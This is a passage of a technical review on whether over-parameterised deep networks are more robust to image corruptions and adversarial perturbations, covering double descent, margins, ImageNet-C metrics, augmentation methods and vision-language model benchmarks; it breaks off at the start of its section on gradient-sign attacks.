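# Robustness of over-parameterised deep networks to image corruptions and adversarial perturbations

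## What over-parameterised networks are and what robustness means

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Most classifiers today are deep neural networks, which compute the scores in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by adjustable numbers (the parameters, or weights) and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. Such networks often have more parameters than they need to fit their training images exactly. They also make mistakes that people would not. Blur, fog or sensor noise lowers their accuracy, and someone can deliberately compute a change that flips a prediction but is too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have long disagreed about whether the extra parameters reduce these failures or make them worse.

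In this section, n is the number of training examples, d is the number of pixel values in an image, and p is the number of parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to make the loss small. The loss is a penalty for scores that favour the wrong class or favour the right one only weakly, averaged over the n examples. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes the loss on a small random batch of images, changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Test accuracy is the share of images outside the training set that the trained network classifies correctly, and test error is the share it misclassifies.

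Most of the relevant experiments use a few public datasets. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, so d = 784. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072. ImageNet has over a million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A ResNet is a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image) with shortcut connections that add a block's input to its output. A WideResNet is a ResNet with more channels (filters) in each layer. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and mixes information between all of them at each layer. Width is the number of units or channels in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. A sub-network keeps only some of a network's weights, channels or paths. It is also a classifier, but usually a poor one unless it is carefully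 selected or retrained.

### Interpolation and the parameter count

A network interpolates its training data when it predicts the dataset's label for every training example, even when that label is wrong. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Chen, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) calls a network over-parameterised when it has more capacity than it needs to interpolate its training data.

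*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed how easily ordinary networks can fit their training data perfectly. Zhang and colleagues trained a small Inception network, with 1,649,402 parameters, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 without regularisation (measures meant to discourage overfitting). When they replaced all the labels with random ones, the network reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the level of chance. With the true labels, it also reached 100% in training but got 85.75% of test images right. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of a million random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can represent any labelling of n examples, where d is the number of input values per example. For CIFAR-10, that is about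 103,000 parameters, a sixteenth of the number in their small Inception network.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if the networks could in effect express only simple functions, they could not fit random labels, and their training error would stay high. Instead, it falls to almost zero. The networks can therefore memorise, and their good test accuracy on true labels must have some cause other than a restriction to simple functions.

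Having more parameters than training examples (p > n) is at best a rough test of whether a network is over-parameterised. The test works for linear regression, where a model with at least as many coefficients as examples can match any labels, barring duplicate inputs. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) argue in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* that a network with K outputs should need about n × K parameters, because it has to get K numbers right for each example. Their two-layer network started to interpolate 4,000 MNIST digits near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. The same rule would require a billion parameters for ImageNet, yet the Inception network that nearly memorised random ImageNet labels had far fewer. The rule is probably too strict for classification, where the correct score only has to be the largest, not match an exact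 value.

The threshold also depends on the labels and the training method. With weight decay (a penalty on large weights), Zhang and colleagues' version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, fitted the true CIFAR-10 labels perfectly but failed to converge on random labels. When weight decay was turned off, the network fitted random labels almost perfectly with the same number of parameters.

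Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, measured the threshold directly. They trained a network on a small sample and, each time it reached 100% training accuracy, retrained it from scratch on more examples until it could no longer fit them all. To exclude runs that had stopped too soon, they checked that the gradients were small, the loss had settled and training had ended in a true minimum. The networks could often fit far fewer examples than they had parameters. The number they could fit was higher for correct labels than for random ones, higher for convolutional networks than for fully connected ones, and higher with SGD than with full-batch gradient descent. On a synthetic set of 20 million images, convolutional networks fitted more correctly labelled images than they had parameters.

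*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) had already formalised this by defining the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest n for which it achieves, on average, close to zero training error on n examples from a given distribution. Longer training raises this complexity. Strictly speaking, then, "over-parameterised" describes a network together with its data, labels and training procedure, so a paper that reports only the parameter count p gives an incomplete description.

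### Double descent

Classical statistics predicts that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows. The error first falls because the model captures more of the real pattern, then rises because the model starts to fit noise in the training data. Belkin and colleagues extended the curve past the interpolation point, where the model is just large enough to fit its training data exactly. They found that test error peaks there and then falls again, often below the minimum of the U, and called this double descent.

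Their explanation concerns which function training selects from those that fit the data. At the threshold, the model can only just fit the data, and Nakkiran and colleagues say there is effectively only one solution. Making it fit a few noisy labels badly distorts it everywhere else. Beyond the threshold, many solutions fit, and some are much smoother. Belkin and colleagues illustrated this with ten data points on a line and a model whose first layer is random and fixed, so that only the output weights adapt. With 40 random features, the curve through the points swings widely, and its coefficient vector has a scaled norm (a measure of length) of about 695. With 4,000 features, the curve is visibly smoother and the norm is about 159. However, they deliberately chose the smallest-norm solution, and they only conjecture that SGD tends towards similar solutions in deep networks.

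Whether deep networks show the peak depends on the data and how they are trained. Nakkiran and colleagues trained 18-layer ResNets of many widths on CIFAR-10 and saw a clear peak when 15% of the labels were wrong. With clean labels the peak shrank to a plateau, although on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it appeared without added noise. Label noise, data augmentation and extra training examples all moved the peak towards larger networks, as expected if each makes interpolation harder. More data can therefore raise test error for networks near the threshold. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the same work, links the effect to training without early stopping or regularisation, so many practical networks may never show it. Nakkiran and colleagues also found a marked peak in error under attack, even without label noise, when they used adversarial training, which means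 training on perturbed images recomputed against the current network.

Some researchers dispute that double descent overturns the classical picture. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) re-ran Belkin and colleagues' experiments with decision trees, boosting and linear regression. In the tree experiment, the horizontal axis counts the leaves of one tree until it can grow no further, then counts the number of trees being averaged. The second descent begins exactly at this switch, and switching earlier moves the peak. When Curth and colleagues instead counted the parameters that a model effectively uses on new inputs, the curves returned to roughly the classical U shape. Their re-analysis did not include deep networks, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reports double descent in both a ResNet and a linear model. It argues that the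 larger models in the second descent are more compressible and therefore simpler in the relevant sense.

Smoothness also does not guarantee correct predictions. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found that large networks fit even mislabelled training images smoothly, so they confidently predict the wrong label for nearby images.

### Norms, Lipschitz constants and margins

Describing how smooth a classifier is requires a measure of the distance between two images. For an image of three pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, the perturbation δ = (0.01, 0.02, −0.02) has an L2 norm, or ordinary length, of √(0.01² + 0.02² + 0.02²) = 0.03. Its L-infinity norm, the largest absolute change to any pixel, is 0.02. The gap between the two norms tends to be larger for larger images. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.02 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.02 but an L2 norm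 of about 1.1. A perturbation budget, written ε, is therefore meaningful only for a specified norm.

The Lipschitz constant of a function g is the smallest number L for which

$$|g(u)-g(v)| \le L\,\|u-v\| \quad \text{for all inputs } u, v.$$

A function's Lipschitz constant is the steepest rate at which its output can change. For a differentiable function on a convex domain (one without gaps or dents), Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give it as the largest L2 norm of the gradient on that domain.

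The margin of an image x is the distance from x to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, but the Lipschitz constant supplies a lower limit. Suppose the network assigns x to class c, and let j be any other class. The score gap g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x) is positive. If L_j is the Lipschitz constant of this gap, then a perturbation δ can reduce it by at most L_j‖δ‖:

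$$g(x+\delta) \ge g(x) - L_j\|\delta\|.$$

The prediction cannot switch to j while the right-hand side is positive, so a switch requires ‖δ‖ to be at least g(x)/L_j. The attacker may pick whichever class is easiest to reach, and hence

$$\text{margin}(x) \ge \min_{j \ne c} \frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{L_j}.$$

If the top two scores are 5 and 3, the gap between them has a Lipschitz constant of 10, and no other class is easier to reach, then no perturbation smaller than 0.2 can change the predicted class. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave the first such guarantees for individual inputs. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proved this form of the guarantee for every norm from L1 to L-infinity.

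In practice the guarantee can be very weak. The easy way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the constants of its layers, which assumes that every layer stretches the same perturbation as much as it can. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used an improved version of this calculation, and on an ordinary small network their bound still came out about 40 times larger than their estimate of the true constant. The guaranteed radius shrinks by the same factor. (They use "prediction margin" for the score gap itself, a common source of confusion.)

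A Lipschitz constant also means little on its own. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Price of Robustness* that one can rescale a network's scores without changing any prediction. Multiplying every score by ten makes the Lipschitz constant and the gaps between scores ten times larger, but leaves the margins unchanged. A claim that larger networks are "smoother" therefore needs the ratio of the gap to the Lipschitz constant, or the margin itself.

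### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, separate two questions that the word robustness tends to blur. Write ŷ(x) for the predicted class and y for the true one. Corruption robustness is an average over a set C of changes such as noise, blur and fog, none of them chosen with the network in mind:

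$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\Pr(\hat y(c(x)) = y)\big].$$

Adversarial robustness concerns the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\Pr\big(\hat y(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\big).$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich write the worst case as a minimum outside the probability. Read literally, this means one perturbation for all images. Attackers normally compute a new perturbation for each image, so the formula here lets the perturbation vary by image.

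A network that classifies an image correctly under 99 of 100 possible changes scores 99% on average-case robustness for that image but zero on worst-case robustness. Researchers can estimate the average by sampling corruptions, but they have to search for the worst case. If the search misses a harmful perturbation, the network looks more robust than it is.

A classifier that answers "cat" to every image has score gaps that never change, so their Lipschitz constants are zero and its margins are infinite. On a test set with ten equally common classes, it gets 10% of images right, whether they are clean, corrupted or under any attack. Both formulas give it a low score because they check the prediction against the true label. Measures of stability alone can rate it as perfect. It gets a perfect result on Hendrycks and Dietterich's score for how often a small change leaves the prediction as it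 was, and in any comparison that reports only how much accuracy a network loses. Tsuzuku and colleagues' training method rewards a guaranteed radius of a chosen size, and they point out that constant functions would become the optimal solution if that radius were set extremely large. Stability figures need to be reported with accuracy, because a network that falls from 90% to 50% under attack is still right more often than one that falls from 55% to 48%.

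### Why size could matter either way

The argument that larger networks can be more robust starts from double descent. A network with more parameters than it needs to fit its training data can fit them with a smoother function. Von Berg and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the data, that a classifier with only about as many parameters as training examples cannot both fit noisy labels exactly and keep a large average margin.

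However, n training examples constrain a network at only n points in a d-dimensional space. Each added parameter can enlarge the set of functions that agree at those points and differ elsewhere, including functions whose decision boundary runs very close to ordinary images. SGD may not find a smooth solution even if one exists, and one part of a network may behave well while another undermines its robustness. Experiments alone have not settled the question. Chen and colleagues list published claims on both sides, and suspect that in some of them the attack failed to find perturbations that existed.

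## Image corruptions: measurement, causes of failure and the effect of network size

Most research on corrupted images uses the ImageNet-C benchmark or a variant of it. Hendrycks and Dietterich built it by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images. The corruptions are three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five levels of severity, the mildest negligible and the strongest nearly destroying the picture. CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent for CIFAR-10.

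Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train networks on these 15 corruptions, because a network trained on them may do well on the benchmark and still fail on a new one, whereas people cope easily with distortions they have never seen. They allow training with other distortions and with standard cropping and mirroring, and they supply four extra corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

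### Corruption error and flip rate

Some corruptions are much harder than others. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet misclassifies 92.3% of images with impulse noise but 56.5% of those with altered brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's errors by AlexNet's. If E_{s,c}(f) is the error of network f under corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c(f) = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}(f)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}(\text{AlexNet})}.$$

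The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

On images with Gaussian noise, AlexNet's average error is 88.6%. ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 80, meaning 80% of AlexNet's error, so it misclassifies about 0.80 × 88.6% = 70.9% of the noisy images, compared with 23.9% of clean images. Its mean corruption error (mCE) over all 15 corruptions is 76.7.

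A network can get a better mCE simply by being more accurate on everything. Relative mCE tries to remove this effect by subtracting each network's clean error first:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c(f) = \frac{\sum_{s}\big(E_{s,c}(f)-E_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)}{\sum_{s}\big(E_{s,c}(\text{AlexNet})-E_{\text{clean}}(\text{AlexNet})\big)}.$$

AlexNet's clean error is 43.5%, so the result for ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise is (70.9 − 23.9)/(88.6 − 43.5) = 1.04, or 104%. ResNet-50 classifies far more noisy images correctly than AlexNet does, but its accuracy drops slightly more when noise is added.

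Relative mCE weights corruptions unequally because it divides a network's increase in error under each corruption by AlexNet's. JPEG compression lowers AlexNet's accuracy by only 17.2 points, while impulse noise lowers it by 48.8. An extra point of error under JPEG compression therefore raises the relative score almost three times as much as an extra point under impulse noise.

Hendrycks and Dietterich's second benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures how often a network's predictions change under very small alterations to an image. It consists of sequences of more than 30 frames. In some, for example, the image slides sideways one pixel at a time. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frame pairs with different predicted classes, except for noise, where each frame is compared with the clean first frame. A network's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip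 rate is the average over the ten kinds of perturbation. When an image gradually changes scale, ResNet-18's prediction flips 15.6% of the time and AlexNet's 23.5%, so ResNet-18's flip rate is 66%.

Networks can rank differently on the two benchmarks. VGG-19, an older convolutional network without shortcut connections, has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9 against 84.7) but a better mean flip rate (66.9 against 72.8).

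### Texture, spatial frequency and normalisation

One explanation for these failures is that networks rely more on texture than on shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 pictures by style transfer, which repaints one image in the texture of another, using only source images that all four of their networks classified correctly. Ten people and the four networks then sorted the pictures into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The much deeper ResNet-152 gave similar results, so extra depth did not remove the bias.

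Training on ImageNet does little to make a network learn shapes. Geirhos and colleagues also tested modified ResNet-50s that could use only small patches of an image. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, the correct class was among the network's top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet images. They also built Stylized-ImageNet, in which every image has the texture of a randomly chosen painting. When a network with the same patch size was trained and tested on that dataset, the figure was only 10.0%.

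Noise, snow and compression disturb fine texture more than outlines, so a network that relies on shape should be more robust. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet chose the shape 81% of the time in the test with contradictory pictures. Training on ordinary and stylised images together lowered the mCE from 76.7 to 69.3 and improved results on 13 of the 15 corruptions, all but zoom blur and brightness. Clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points.

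This is good evidence that the training data causes much of the fragility, since the architecture stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that shape is the reason for the gain, because stylising also doubles the number of training images and makes them far more varied, which might help by itself. The network trained only on stylised images also did worse than an ordinary one on blurred images, even though blur preserves the overall shape.

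Corruptions can also be described by the spatial frequencies they change. An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, where low frequencies make up broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies make up edges and fine grain. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) added one wave pattern of fixed L2 norm at a time to test images and recorded the error for each frequency. A WideResNet trained normally on CIFAR-10 was highly sensitive to every frequency except the very lowest. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive to the lowest.

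The CIFAR-10-C scores show the same trade. Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy under shot noise from 67.7% to 92.3%, but accuracy under fog fell from 90.0% to 71.9%, and under low contrast from 82.3% to 57.0%. Fog and contrast changes are concentrated in the low frequencies. Average accuracy over all the corruptions rose from 77.3% to 82.9%, yet the mCE only went from 100 to 98. The reference network here was the normally trained WideResNet, not AlexNet. It made few errors on fog, so an increase from 10.0% to 28.1% counts as a corruption error of 280. Adversarial training made a similar trade and ended with an mCE of 108. (An mCE on CIFAR-10-C is not comparable with one on ImageNet-C, because the reference networks differ.)

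Yin and colleagues then tested their explanation by training on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. If frequency were all that mattered, this should have helped with real fog, but accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that natural images hold most of their information in the low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones. Frequency therefore seems a decent guide to which networks will cope with noise but a poor guide to which will cope with fog. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, also found that the pattern of sensitivity to different frequencies depends on the dataset, the training method and the architecture.

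Part of the failure comes from batch normalisation, which many convolutional networks use. It takes the values in each channel, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. During training, the network computes these statistics from the current batch of images. At test time, it normally uses stored values from the training set, and those can be wrong for corrupted images.

Suppose that a channel had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, and that fog changes them to 1 and 0.5. Normalising with the stored values gives the next layer inputs with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. That layer was trained on inputs with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the mismatch affects its output and, through it, every later layer.

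Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, re-estimated the statistics from unlabelled test images. With few images the new estimate is unreliable, so they combined it with the stored one. For m test images, the corrected mean is

$$\bar\mu = \frac{N\mu_{\text{train}} + m\,\mu_{\text{test}}}{N+m},$$

where N sets how many test images the stored value is worth. The variance works the same way. No weights change and nobody has to supply labels. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020), an independent study from the same year, also found that correcting the statistics significantly improved robustness.

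If such a simple correction helps, the network had already learned some of the features it needed but was scaling them wrongly. The correction requires a batch of images with the same or similar corruption, which the ordinary ImageNet-C test does not provide. A camera in steady fog could supply such a batch, but a service that receives unrelated photographs one at a time could not. Scores with and without adaptation therefore rest on different assumptions about the available data. The scaling explanation also does not apply to most vision transformers, which normalise each image by its own statistics.

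### AugMix, DeepAugment and unfamiliar corruptions

Training on one kind of noise produces the trade-offs that Yin and colleagues measured, but training on more varied alterations can avoid most of them. They also tested AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations that its designers had tuned for clean accuracy, after removing its brightness and contrast changes. Training with this version gave an average accuracy of 86.1% on CIFAR-10-C and an mCE of 64, and it beat normal training on every corruption except pixelation.

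AugMix targets corruptions more directly. For each training image, it works as follows:

1. Choose one to three simple operations at random, such as rotating, shearing, shifting or reducing the number of colour levels, and apply them one after another.
2. Do this three times from the original image, and average the three results with random weights that sum to one.
3. Blend that average with the original image, again with a random weight, so that the object stays recognisable.
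4. Repeat the whole process to get a second altered image.
5. Train the network to classify the original correctly and to give similar class probabilities for all three images.

The last step uses a consistency penalty. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the predicted probabilities for the original and the two altered images, and let p̄ be their average. The loss is

$$\text{loss}(p_0,y) + \frac{\lambda}{3}\sum_{i=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p),$$

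where KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another (zero if they are equal), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaging several chains gives more variety than one long chain would, without degrading the image as much.

On CIFAR-10, AugMix cut the average error on corrupted images from 28.4% to 12.4%. On ImageNet-P, it lowered the mean flip rate from 57.2 to 37.4. Its operations need to be chosen carefully because a few resemble the corruptions in the benchmarks. For this reason, MosaicML's *AugMix*, the documentation for a software version, lists a "safe" set that leaves out colour, contrast, brightness and sharpness.

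DeepAugment distorts training images with an altered neural network instead of hand-written operations. The network takes an image and returns an image, for instance by compressing and reconstructing it. While the network processes a training image, DeepAugment randomly changes its weights and internal values, for example by setting some to zero or reversing their signs. The output usually still shows the same object, but with odd distortions of colour, texture and sharpness. The classifier trains on both the clean images and the distorted copies, which keep their original labels. AugMix can be used together with DeepAugment.

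Such methods may improve networks' performance on the benchmark's artificial corruptions more than on real ones. One check is to test the networks on photographs that were blurry when taken. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an average error of 65% on ImageNet-C's four blurs and 58.7% on a set of real blurry photographs. DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced the error to 45% on the artificial blurs and 51.7% on the real ones, so the improvement on real blurs was about a third as large.

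Yin and colleagues' results also suggest that similarity between training and test corruptions matters. They trained networks on all the CIFAR-10-C corruptions they could reproduce except one, then tested on the one left out. Accuracy under shot noise rose from 67.7% to 93.4%, unsurprisingly, since the training set included speckle and impulse noise. Accuracy under fog, which does not closely resemble any of the training corruptions, rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%. In a similar experiment on corrupted MNIST digits, performance on the omitted corruption improved minimally.

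Later researchers measured this similarity directly. They placed image transformations in a feature space and calculated how close each training augmentation came to each test corruption. Closeness correlated strongly with performance. When they built new corruptions that were perceptually unlike those in ImageNet-C, recent augmentation methods did significantly worse. A low score on ImageNet-C thus shows robustness to ImageNet-C's corruptions and their neighbours, and rather less about corruptions in general. This matters when comparing network sizes too, since a large network trained with heavy augmentation may owe its score to the augmentation. (Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *Improving Robustness by Enhancing Weak Subnets*, report gains on top of AugMix and DeepAugment from strengthening a network's weakest sub-networks.)

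### Larger networks on ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich's original comparison remains useful because the networks were trained only on clean ImageNet images, so extra data and special augmentation cannot explain the differences between them.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
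| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

The number in each name is the number of layers. A DenseNet passes the output of each layer to all later layers in the same block, and a ResNeXt splits each block into many parallel paths.

ResNet-50 has a clearly lower mCE than ResNet-18 because it is better at recognising images in general, but it loses about as much accuracy to corruption. Multiplying the corruption errors by AlexNet's published error rates turns them back into ordinary percentages. ResNet-18 misclassifies about 67% of corrupted images and ResNet-50 about 61%, and the clean error also falls by about six points.

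In the other two pairs, the larger network improves more on corrupted images than on clean ones. DenseNet-161's clean error is 2.7 points lower than DenseNet-121's, and its mCE is 7.0 lower, which is very roughly five points of error on corrupted images. ResNeXt-101 improves on ResNeXt-50 by 1.9 points on clean images and about four or five on corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that capacity and redundancy make networks more stable under corruption, and add that smaller, pruned networks did worse.

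I would not read too much into the parameter count itself, a cautious reader might say, and the table supports that caution.

DenseNet-121 has a lower mCE than ResNet-50, despite having a higher clean error and fewer parameters (roughly 8 million against 25 million). ResNeXt-50 is about the same size as ResNet-50, but its mCE is 8.5 points lower. In these comparisons, how the layers connect matters at least as much as the number of weights. The two DenseNets differ in both depth and width, so comparing them cannot show which of the two helped.

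On real blurry photographs, tripling a network's depth reduced error about as much as changing the training data or the augmentation. ResNet-50 had an error of 58.7%, compared with 54.3% for the much deeper ResNet-152. Pretraining ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, lowered its error to 54.8%. Of the augmentation methods, AugMix lowered it to 54.4% and DeepAugment to 54.2%. Some of the gain from depth must come from higher accuracy in general.

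At larger scales, the effects of network size, data and augmentation become hard to separate. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) reports significant improvements on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. Its method uses a trained network to label a huge collection of unlabelled images, then trains an equally large or larger network on them under heavy augmentation. All three factors therefore change, and clean accuracy rises as well. Comparisons between vision transformers and convolutional networks often have the same problem, because the strongest transformers tend to be pre-trained on more data. Isolating the effect of parameter count would require training networks of several widths with the same data, augmentation and procedure, and comparing them at equal clean accuracy. Von Berg and colleagues varied width on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that the average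 margin grew with it, but margins do not measure accuracy under fog or blur.

### Spurious cues and distribution shift

Theoretical results are also mixed. Corruption is one kind of distribution shift, meaning that test images come from a different source than training images. Von Berg and colleagues cite Hao and colleagues (2024), who find that over-parameterisation helps under such shifts, and Sagawa and colleagues (2020), who find that it can hurt.

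Sagawa and colleagues studied spurious cues, which predict the label in most training images but have nothing to do with the object. If 95% of the waterbirds in a dataset appear over water, a very large network can use the background to classify those and memorise the remaining 5% one by one. Its training error is zero, but it will misclassify new waterbirds photographed on land. A smaller network cannot memorise the exceptions, so if training gives them extra weight, it has to find a feature that works for both groups, such as the bird itself. Average accuracy can therefore improve with network size while accuracy on the rare group gets worse.

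Hao and colleagues analysed a model with random, fixed features. Such a model can fit noisy training labels with almost no harm on ordinary test data and still perform badly after a shift in the data, because the shift amplifies the noise it has fitted. Adding features spreads that noise over more directions and reduces the damage.

These results are compatible because one concerns a misleading cue and the other fitted noise. It is less clear which is closer to ImageNet-C. Texture resembles a spurious cue in that it predicts the class on clean images and fails on corrupted ones. But texture usually belongs to the object, and snow removes it without adding another class's texture. Sagawa and colleagues' finding is therefore a reason to check rare groups separately, but it is not direct evidence that large networks handle noise or blur badly.

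### Vision-language models

Much recent work tests vision-language models, which take an image and a text question and produce a text answer. They have billions of parameters and train on very large collections of images. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes them as fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because the training data contains many images with such corruptions. If so, these tests break the rule that a network must not have trained on the test corruptions, and a good score is weaker evidence of robustness to unfamiliar corruptions.

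*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 models from four families on 49 kinds of corruption. How bad an image looked poorly predicted how much accuracy fell. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test about images, severe darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while the mildest glass blur lowered it by 8.1. Turning the image upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points, and enlarging the image by resampling lowered accuracy by up to 34. Saxena and colleagues suspect that distortions of local geometry disrupt the patches that vision transformers use, but they did not test this.

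They also conclude that parameter count does not determine robustness. Their main results for the three model families with several sizes are below. "Benefit lost" is the average drop in accuracy under corruption, divided by how much more accurate the model is with the image than without it.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Benefit lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4 | 77.5 | 3.9 |
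| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2 | 70.8 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | 62.9 | 3.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3 | 98.3 | 7.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1 | 81.2 | 6.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6 | 92.0 | 6.0 |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5 | 79.2 | 5.5 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 78.2 | 4.4 |

The reference model for this mCE is Gemma-3-12B, so the scores can't be compared with those on ImageNet-C. The conclusion holds across families, because the smallest Qwen model loses less accuracy than the largest InternVL model. Within each family, the largest model does lose the least, but the differences are less than one point of accuracy, or fewer than nine of the 869 questions. The 30B model is also a doubtful example of a larger network, because it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

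On MMMU-Pro, a harder test that depends more on reasoning, the Qwen family shows the same pattern as ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, but more strongly. From the smallest model to the largest, clean accuracy rises from 31.5% to 40.7% and the mCE improves from 98.9 to 89.0, but the benefit lost rises from −6.8% to 12.1%. The negative figure means that the smallest model did slightly better on corrupted images than on clean ones. That model gains only 7.1 points from seeing the image, so corruption can remove little benefit.

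Accuracy alone can also fail to show the harm that corruption does. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models on questions chosen because corruption affected the answers. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy because unstable wrong answers happened to become right, but the probabilities that the models gave to the options became less reliable. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises a study of 84 versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. The architecture of the image encoder strongly affected sensitivity to blur, and fine-tuning could weaken a preference for shape that helps robustness.

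## Adversarial perturbations: attacks, adversarial training and reliable testing

Adversarial perturbations target a particular network, unlike fog or noise. Biggio and colleagues and Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that neural networks are vulnerable to them. Researchers have since proposed hundreds of defences, many of which failed when tested with better attacks. A figure for robust accuracy is therefore reliable only if it was measured with a strong attack.

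### The attacker's problem

Let ℓ(x, y) be a trained network's loss on an image x whose true class is y. Chen and colleagues state the attacker's problem as a constrained maximisation:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \ell(x+\delta,\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon \ \text{ and }\ x+\delta\in[0,1]^d.$$

The second condition keeps every pixel value valid. An adversarial example is an image x + δ that meets both conditions and that the network misclassifies. Attackers maximise the loss rather than the error because the error is either 0 or 1 and has no useful gradient.

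Specifying the problem fully requires fixing the norm, the budget ε and the attacker's knowledge. On CIFAR-10, the usual budget is 8/255 (about 0.031) in the L-infinity norm, so each colour value may change by up to eight of its 255 brightness steps. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and all the weights, and can use them to compute gradients. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and observe the outputs. Black-box attackers commonly compute perturbations on a substitute network and hope that they transfer to the target network.

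Nobody can solve the maximisation exactly for a large network. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy because it can miss harmful perturbations. If it makes the network misclassify an image, the network is not robust on that image, but if it fails, a harmful perturbation may still exist. Certified methods, such as the Lipschitz guarantee described earlier or randomised smoothing, give a lower bound, which is often far too low.

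### Gradient-sign attacks and projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x,y)\big).$$

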